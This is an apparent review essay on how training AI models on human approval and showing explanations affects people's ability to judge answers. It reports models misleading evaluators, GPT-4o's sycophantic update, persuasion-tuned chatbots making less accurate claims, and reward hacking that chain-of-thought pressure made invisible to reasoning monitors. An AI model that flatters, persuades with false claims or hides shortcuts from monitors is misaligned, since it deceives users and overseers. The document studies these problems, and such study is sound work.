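Several checks support the result. Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and dropped those who did badly, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. Errors still increased for 71% and 76% of readers, depending on the reward model, and for 90% of programmers. People also hadn't stopped trying. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

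In the most useful check, Wen and colleagues replaced approval with correctness, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than they did after training on approval. The fault therefore lay mainly in rewarding approval, not in the training method itself.

These findings have limits. With only ten programmers, the rise in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Current models would get many of the reading-test questions right, leaving fewer wrong answers to defend, but people now give models work that is much harder to check than that test.

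The time limit also matters, because most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so the readers could only skim it. This is a fair model of a user who glances at a chatbot's answer and rates it, but not of an auditor who has several hours to check it.

The reading model may not have been given the passage during training. A table of training data in the paper lists its input as the question and answer options but doesn't mention the passage. If the passage was missing, the model had little chance of becoming more accurate and was almost certain to invent evidence. The table may be shorthand, since some of the model's arguments quoted the passages and rewarding right answers did raise correctness. The programming result doesn't depend on this detail.

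### The GPT-4o update

A much larger model went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

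OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

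The release process failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, which answers they preferred and how they used the product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because behaviour that earns undeserved approval in training will also earn it in the trial.

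The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a test that separated their effects. It also did not report whether users became worse at spotting wrong answers. The episode adds scale to Wen and colleagues' result, because a leading company with many other reward signals and expert testers still shipped a model that pleased people too much.

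OpenAI has since made sycophancy tests part of its release process and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery, which people may tire of, but it will help less with errors that users never discover, since they have no reason to become dissatisfied with those answers.

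### Selecting replies for persuasion

False claims in a long, well-argued reply are harder to notice than flattery. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate such claims are when chatbots are scored on how well they persuade. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on a political issue before and after talking with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the chatbots had made. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

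In part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This left the chatbot unchanged, but picking the top-scoring reply favours the same kind of text as training on the score would.

With two open models, one small and one large, the selection made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Both effects are small. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points.

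The difference between two releases of GPT-4o was much larger. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Both versions came out before the sycophantic update. The two releases are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably caused the difference, but outsiders can't tell which part of it did.

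The chatbots in the study apparently became more persuasive by making more factual claims, and the extra claims were less reliable. Each additional claim, true or false, went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the larger open model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods don't persuade people better than facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, chatbots made 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. An ordinary reader is unlikely to check 22 claims in a conversation, especially as the average one lasted nine minutes.

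Training on people's reactions did not always reduce accuracy. The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because many of the examples came from larger and more accurate models. It had no clear effect on persuasion.

The study can't show whether selecting replies for persuasion makes people worse at judging them, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong and participants did not have to say which claims were true. It does show that replies can become less accurate when the score doesn't account for accuracy. The same could happen to explanations if a developer scores them by how often users accept the answer, because users may accept an answer more often when its explanation has more supporting detail, whether or not the detail is right.

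### Training on written reasoning

A developer may want to use the reasoning that a model writes before it answers as evidence of how it reached the answer, but training can damage that evidence. A model can sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut that does not solve the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If training also scores the reasoning, the model can raise its score by leaving out any mention of the shortcut.

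Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how large this effect can be. Google analysed an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

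If the signs in the solutions track real shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 it took at the start. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it took silently rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

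In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but each result comes from a single run, and the original run was small and did not produce a released model.

The pressure in this run came from the training process, but user ratings can have a similar effect. If a chatbot displays reasoning that admits to a guess or a skipped step, some users will give the answer a thumbs-down, and a developer who trains on those ratings will make such admissions rarer. The chatbot could learn to guess less, or it could learn only to leave out the admission, which is often the easier change. Users would see the same reassuring text either way. How strong this effect is with real user ratings is still an open question, and probably depends on whether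 the developer trains the displayed text directly or only the final answer.

### When approval is good evidence

Training on approval can also be very effective, for the same mathematical reason that it can be dangerous. If 60% of raters now prefer the right answer, training the earlier chatbot with the same penalty for drift raises its share of right answers from 75% to over 99%. In principle, raters who are only slightly better than chance can train a model that is much more reliable than they are.

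This works only if raters pick the right answer more often than not on each kind of question. Suppose they pick it 90% of the time on easy questions but 30% of the time on hard ones, where wrong answers sound better. Training will then improve answers to the easy questions and make answers to the hard ones worse. If half the questions are easy, the raters' overall accuracy is still 60%, which hides the problem.

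Human feedback is much better for training when people have time to check their work, though it is also expensive. The answer key that Wen and colleagues used for the reading test also came from human judgement, with three to five people working on each question without a time limit. When the researchers trained the reading model on that key instead of on a model of human approval, its answers became more accurate.

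Rewarding the reading model only for correct answers did not train it to explain well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing, and readers often said they were unsure. An explanation that nobody can follow is of little use even when the answer is right. Readers are well placed to report this kind of failure, since they don't need the answer key to know they are lost. OpenAI likewise still calls thumbs-down data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

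A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it may mean that the user checked the answer and found it right, or only that the answer looked right. A developer can plant wrong answers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, to estimate how often a thumbs-up is based only on how the answer looked.

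## Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

Training on approval can make an AI's explanations more persuasive, but even explanations without such training often make people more willing to accept an answer. Like the persuasive display in the opening section's example, they can raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

### Why reasons persuade

A person who explains something clearly usually knows the subject, so listeners reasonably take fluency as a sign of competence. Fluency is a much weaker sign in a language model, which writes well whether its answer is right or wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, suggest that written explanations persuade partly because they take little effort to follow. Someone who sees a heat map over a photograph of a mole has to work out what the coloured areas mean,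 while a paragraph of text gives them the whole argument.

Most explanations give reasons for only one answer. If that answer is wrong, readers have to think of the evidence against it themselves. These reasons may even change what they see. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone who reads about an "irregular border" may look again at an ambiguous photograph and find one.

Explanations may have some effect whatever their quality. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong. In the dermatology study, when the AI was right, lay people did better with a language model's text than with a heat map or a set of similar images. This advantage was more noticeable among explanations that three dermatologists had graded as poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,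 reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

A coherent explanation can also make readers feel they understand how the AI reached its answer. They then feel less need to keep checking, even though they can follow the argument without finding out whether the answer is correct.

These effects usually occur together, and few experiments separate them. Deferring to an AI is also sometimes reasonable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and treats it as appropriate or not depending on how good the recommendation is and why the person accepts it.

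### The experiments that changed opinion

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, they become more accurate simply by agreeing with it more often. Several studies before 2021 found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations, but in all eight such studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI would have done better by itself. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

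Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on law-school questions. The AI scored 84% on both kinds of review and 65% on the questions. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. Each person judged either 50 reviews or 20 questions. People who judged reviews learned after each one whether they had been right. They also earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

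The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score but no explanation. This is a stricter comparison than showing the answer alone, because a low confidence score already gives some warning of a mistake.

No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer and confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. These averages combine two opposite effects, because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but the same kind of explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong.

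The law questions show how this could happen. The explanations of the correct answers came from a preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote supporting arguments of similar tone and length for the wrong ones. Every answer the AI might recommend therefore came with a plausible argument.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw them learned to rely on the AI less. Among the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, about 30% of those who worked on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

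When the researchers replaced the software's highlights with phrases that one of them had picked by hand, more people called the explanations useful (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but accuracy did not significantly improve. They also tried an adaptive display, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer as well whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy was no better. Part of the reason may be that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so doubting all 25 equally would have led people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

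In written comments from people who had seen explanations, only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used them to skim the text faster.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. This is less certain than their finding that explanations don't help overall, because the significance tests they report compare overall accuracy and each person saw only seven or eight wrong recommendations. But the experiments removed the main reason to think that explanations improved judgement, because the gains in earlier studies could have come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

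### What the pooled studies add

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as a number of standard deviations, written g, so that they could combine results from different tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis by the same team, uses software to keep adding new studies. Both compare people who have AI help with people alone, and with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone:

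| Meta-analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| *AutoAnalysis* (2026) | +0.53 | −0.35 |

On average, AI help improves people's performance by a fair amount, but people working with AI still do worse than the better of the two would alone. The newer estimate of that shortfall comes from 171 results and has a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The shortfall seems to persist with newer AI.

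People can fall behind a better AI by rejecting its right answers as well as by accepting its wrong ones, so these averages don't show that explanations are persuasive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a more relevant reanalysis of the 2024 data, found that neither explanations nor confidence scores led people with AI to outperform the better of the two working alone. People with AI did tend to do so in the few studies that told them how their decisions had turned out, especially when they also saw explanations.

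That is plausible, since feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation come with mistakes. It also fits the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants got feedback and did better with AI help than either they or the AI did alone. However, few studies have included feedback, and people who review AI output at work may not find out for months, or ever, whether they were right.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

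Palod and colleagues compared explanations from language models in the test with exam problems described earlier, in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw reasoning is open to users. Each of five groups saw one display:

- **Answer only:** the problem and the AI's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 wrote on its way to the answer.
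- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots show.
- **One-sided explanation:** up to 250 words from a third model, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not.

The table gives the acceptance rates and helpfulness ratings that Palod and colleagues report. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias, where a negative value means a lean towards accepting) are calculated from the acceptance rates.

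| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

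Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones, which is the effect an informative explanation should have. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both, and it did so more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (4 points).

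They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only display where people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But this was also true of the summary and, by a fifth of a point, of the trace. The trace and the two-sided explanation have practically the same d′. They differ mainly in acceptance bias, since people who saw the trace were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

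### What 25 people per group can establish

With groups this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two values of d′ is roughly ±0.5. The largest gap in the table, between the trace and the answer alone, is 0.42, so the experiment can't establish that any of the explanations improved discrimination, let alone rank them. Researchers would need around 90 people per group for a good chance of detecting the gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone. They would need thousands to distinguish the two-sided explanation from the trace, if the two differ at all.

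An appendix to the paper reports significance tests comparing the two-sided explanation with each of the other displays. People were more accurate with it than with the answer alone (60.4% against 53.1%, p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). But people who saw the trace were right 60.5% of the time, so accuracy supports showing the trace instead of the answer alone about as strongly as it supports showing the two-sided explanation. None of the tests compares discrimination.

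Even the two significant results are fragile. The same appendix gives simpler confidence intervals for both comparisons, and these include zero. Palod and colleagues also ran twelve such tests on people's judgements, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

The two-sided explanation may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, because people accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with any other display. But they might have become equally cautious if the researchers had simply warned them that half the answers were wrong. One published example supports this suspicion, because its case against the AI's answer gives people a reason to doubt any answer, right or wrong. The AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could make in such a calculation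 but that the AI had not made.

People's familiarity with a problem also seemed to matter, although splitting each group three ways leaves few judgements to compare. On problems that people said they might solve with more time, they were right 64% of the time with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could not solve, they were right between 56% and 59% of the time with the trace, the summary or the two-sided explanation, and 51% of the time, about chance, with the one-sided explanation.

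### Feeling helped

After each problem, people said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanation, which a different model had written afterwards without seeing the reasoning, and least often for the trace, the only text R1 had produced while working out its answer.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers people accepted when they found an explanation helpful and when they did not:

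| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Two-sided, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Two-sided, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When people felt that the trace had helped them understand, they accepted nearly every answer and barely distinguished right ones from wrong ones. They distinguished them much better when they felt it had not helped. The pattern was reversed with the two-sided explanation, so people's feeling that they understood is not always a bad sign. It is also unclear whether that feeling led people to accept answers or accepting answers led to the feeling, because they rated helpfulness after judging the answer. Someone who has just accepted an answer may be more inclined to say that the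 reasoning made sense.

Helpfulness ratings differed so much between displays that 25 people per group were more than enough to detect the differences. People rated the one-sided explanation more helpful than the two-sided one, and the two-sided one more helpful than the trace (p < 0.001 for both). A designer running a study this size would learn which explanation people found most helpful, but not which one improved their judgement.

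### Explanations written to mislead

Palod and colleagues' explanations misled people only because some of the answers were wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations that an attacker might write to make people trust a wrong answer. In their experiment, 205 people each saw 40 answers, 10 right and 30 wrong, to questions on subjects from medicine to law. A language model justified each answer in an assigned style, and the researchers removed explanations that another model had rated least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was mainly based on.

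People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. In these ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-equality is less striking than it appears, because a person who noticed an error would probably say that they had relied on their own knowledge, which removes that rating from the first comparison. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a statistically significant but small gap on a seven-point scale. Trust also fell slowly, from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

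The experiment measured trust ratings, not whether people accepted or rejected answers. No group saw answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations kept people's trust best when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and references to sources or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. They also ranked 126 combinations of styles, but each had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers, so much of the order may be due to chance. The broad preference for expert-like text rests on many more ratings. This preference makes it difficult to protect people from misleading explanations, because honest ones often look the same. Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check the numbers and citations in an explanation and mark any it can't verify,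 though they did not test this.

People were far better at resisting misleading explanations of easy questions, where they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Subject mattered too:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
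| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise reasoning more closely than facts. This doesn't explain the results for politics and history very well, as history questions often depend on facts. The questions in some subjects may simply have been easier.

In Fan and colleagues' study, people who already trusted AI seem to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people with less initial trust did. They gave right answers much higher ratings than wrong ones (5.78 against 4.61), and this gap was larger than for people with less initial trust. Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable because they rated wrong answers relatively highly, but they were readier to trust in general. People aged 18 to 24 are a clearer case of vulnerability,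 because they trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, compared with about 0.6 for people aged 45 to 64.

### Lay people and doctors

Xu and colleagues published their dermatology study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by a language model.

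| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

This is the clearest example here of a persuasive explanation. The displays rank in the same order in all three columns, so the display that helped people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation harmed people significantly more than the prediction alone (p = 0.035) and weakened the match between their confidence and their accuracy.

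Written explanations produced the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right 83% of the time. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would have done more harm than good if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. That threshold assumes a missed cancer is no worse than a false alarm. Most of the improvement with AI help came from people recognising harmless moles.

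In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph from a much longer list. AI help raised the share of correct first choices by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, and Zewe likewise describes clinicians as catching them.

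The experiment's accuracy results don't show how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong suggestions. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have shown no loss of accuracy. The researchers would need to report how often this happened separately.

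A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is fairer. The students were somewhat more likely than physicians to be classed as deferential (p = 0.037). But Xu and colleagues class people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, which includes anyone who ignored the AI's wrong suggestion and still could not name the disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%), since less skilled people are more likely to get the two cases that were hard for the AI wrong even without its advice.

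Knowledge may still protect people, because an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a beginner the explanation may be most of the evidence. With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. However, they gained less accuracy from these explanations than from the prediction alone (17.7 points against 25.8), though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was also 19 points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

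Other studies of doctors have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists could have raised their score by following the AI more often, if the AI was more accurate than they were. They could not have raised it just by diagnosing melanoma more often, because the score gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both a benefit and a harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

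## Whether explanations help people predict a model and find its flaws

A doctor checking one diagnosis needs to know whether it is right, but a hospital deciding whether to buy diagnostic software needs to know how the software will behave on future patients and whether it has learned to rely on something irrelevant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Such a model can get many diagnoses right, so someone checking them one at a time could easily miss the problem.

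Researchers test this broader knowledge by asking people to predict a model's outputs or by hiding a flaw in the model and seeing whether people find it.

### Predicting the model

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tests. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the model's output on a changed version of the input. In both tests, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

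Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans. Someone sees 40 applications with the model's decisions, then predicts its decision on an altered version of each, with a different income or postcode. They get 24 right (60%) without explanations and 30 right (75%) with them, so the explanations raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. Some researchers instead divide the second figure by the first, which gives 1.25. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this prediction test to models that answer questions, and changes only the explanation between the two rounds.

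This score is easy to inflate by accident. LIME, a common method that approximates a model with a simple formula around one input, displays an estimate of the model's output. If people see that estimate for the loan they are predicting, they can get all 40 right by copying it, and the explanations will seem to have added 40 points. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. In their counterfactual test, the explanations covered only the original inputs, and half of the alterations left the model's output unchanged.

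They made two other corrections. If a model is right 90% of the time, anyone who knows the true answers can predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model, so they made sure the model was wrong on half of the test inputs. They also required a prediction on every input. Suppose an explanation covers only 10 of the 40 altered applications but lets people predict all 10. People who could skip the other 30 would score 100%, but people who had to answer them and got 60% of them right would score 70% overall.

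### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some background in computing or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs on reviews and 71% on census records.

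LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11 points on census records. A method that compared each input with a typical example raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. These were the only significant results among the 20 comparisons in the paper's main tables, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed real benefits.

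To help people predict how a model will treat a new input, an explanation has to apply to that input. In one case, a model called a review positive, and the explanation was a rule consisting of the single word "bittersweet". When the review was altered, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet" among other changes, the model switched to negative. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict the switch. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations on both precision (whether the predictions people draw from them are right) and generality (whether they also reveal how the model treats other inputs).

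The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. A combination of four methods was among the highest rated, but it raised students' accuracy by only 4 points on reviews and almost nothing on census records. A student's rating of an explanation did not predict whether they would get the next answer right, though the data do not rule out a modest link.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. The researchers compared the groups on apartments for which every group saw the same predictions.

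The researchers measured simulation error as |m − u|, where m is the model's price and u is the person's guess at it. If the model's price is $1.2 million and the person guesses $1 million, the error is $200,000. People who saw the two-feature formula clearly had the smallest errors. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

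The formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, but it comes largely from one very odd apartment.

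The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People's confidence in the model was a poor guide to how well they could predict it or notice its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw eight features and no formula, but the second experiment did not repeat this result.

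People can therefore get better at predicting a model without making better decisions. Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals, described earlier, suggest the same, since asking people to guess the AI's answer did not show which explanation would help them catch its mistakes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heat map, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Participants studied 15 images in batches of five. After each batch they predicted the model's output on seven new images, without any heat maps to give the answer away. About 240 people took part for each of three tasks:

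| Task | Correct predictions without maps | With the best map |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% |

The husky model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. People who saw the maps became much better at predicting its output, which is good evidence that explanations can reveal a flaw. A control group who saw maps unrelated to the model did slightly worse than people with no maps, so the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

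None of the heat maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not what it uses about that part. Highlighted snow is enough to show that the husky model relies on it, but highlighted ears don't show whether the fox model uses their length, shape or colour.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drives the model's output. A common test for heat maps is to delete the pixels they mark as most important and see how far the model's score for its answer drops. Colin and colleagues found that maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people than maps that did worse, and perhaps slightly less useful. A developer who uses this test to choose maps may therefore not choose the ones that help people.

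The apartment formulas were completely faithful, because each formula was the model. Yet of the four displays, the eight-feature formula left people worst at predicting the model, and they did better with no formula at all. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. That restriction matters here because a computer could have used the eight-feature formula to predict every price the model gave, but people could not do the arithmetic in their heads.

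An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose the bank's model rejects everyone from certain poor postcodes, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. Most people in those postcodes have low incomes, so someone who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. They will be wrong about a well-paid applicant from one of those postcodes, and they won't discover that the model discriminates by address. A forward test on ordinary applications could miss the explanation's error, but a counterfactual test that raises the applicant's income without changing the postcode would expose it.

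Language models can explain their own behaviour in writing that is easier to read than a formula but may not be faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested such explanations on cases where a model had done something unusual or made a mistake. Five other AI models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, stood in for human readers and predicted how changes to the prompt would affect the behaviour. The explanations did not help them. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

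That result may not carry over to people, but it suggests that an explanation's value depends on how much the reader could work out without it. It also matters for attempts to use the prediction test as a reward, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), because a reward based on weak predictors could favour explanations that mislead stronger predictors.

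### Planted flaws

Predicting outputs is an indirect way to find a flaw. A planted-flaw test measures it directly:

1. Researchers train one model with a known defect and another without it.
2. They check that the first model really relies on the defect and the second does not.
3. People examine one of the models, with or without an explanation tool.
4. They say what is wrong with it, or whether they would release it.

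Testing a tool on a sound model is as important as testing it on a flawed one, because it shows whether the tool helps people tell the two apart or only makes them more likely to reject any model.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first tested the heat maps themselves. They trained a model on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model could then classify backgrounds with no animal in them 97% of the time, and the heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

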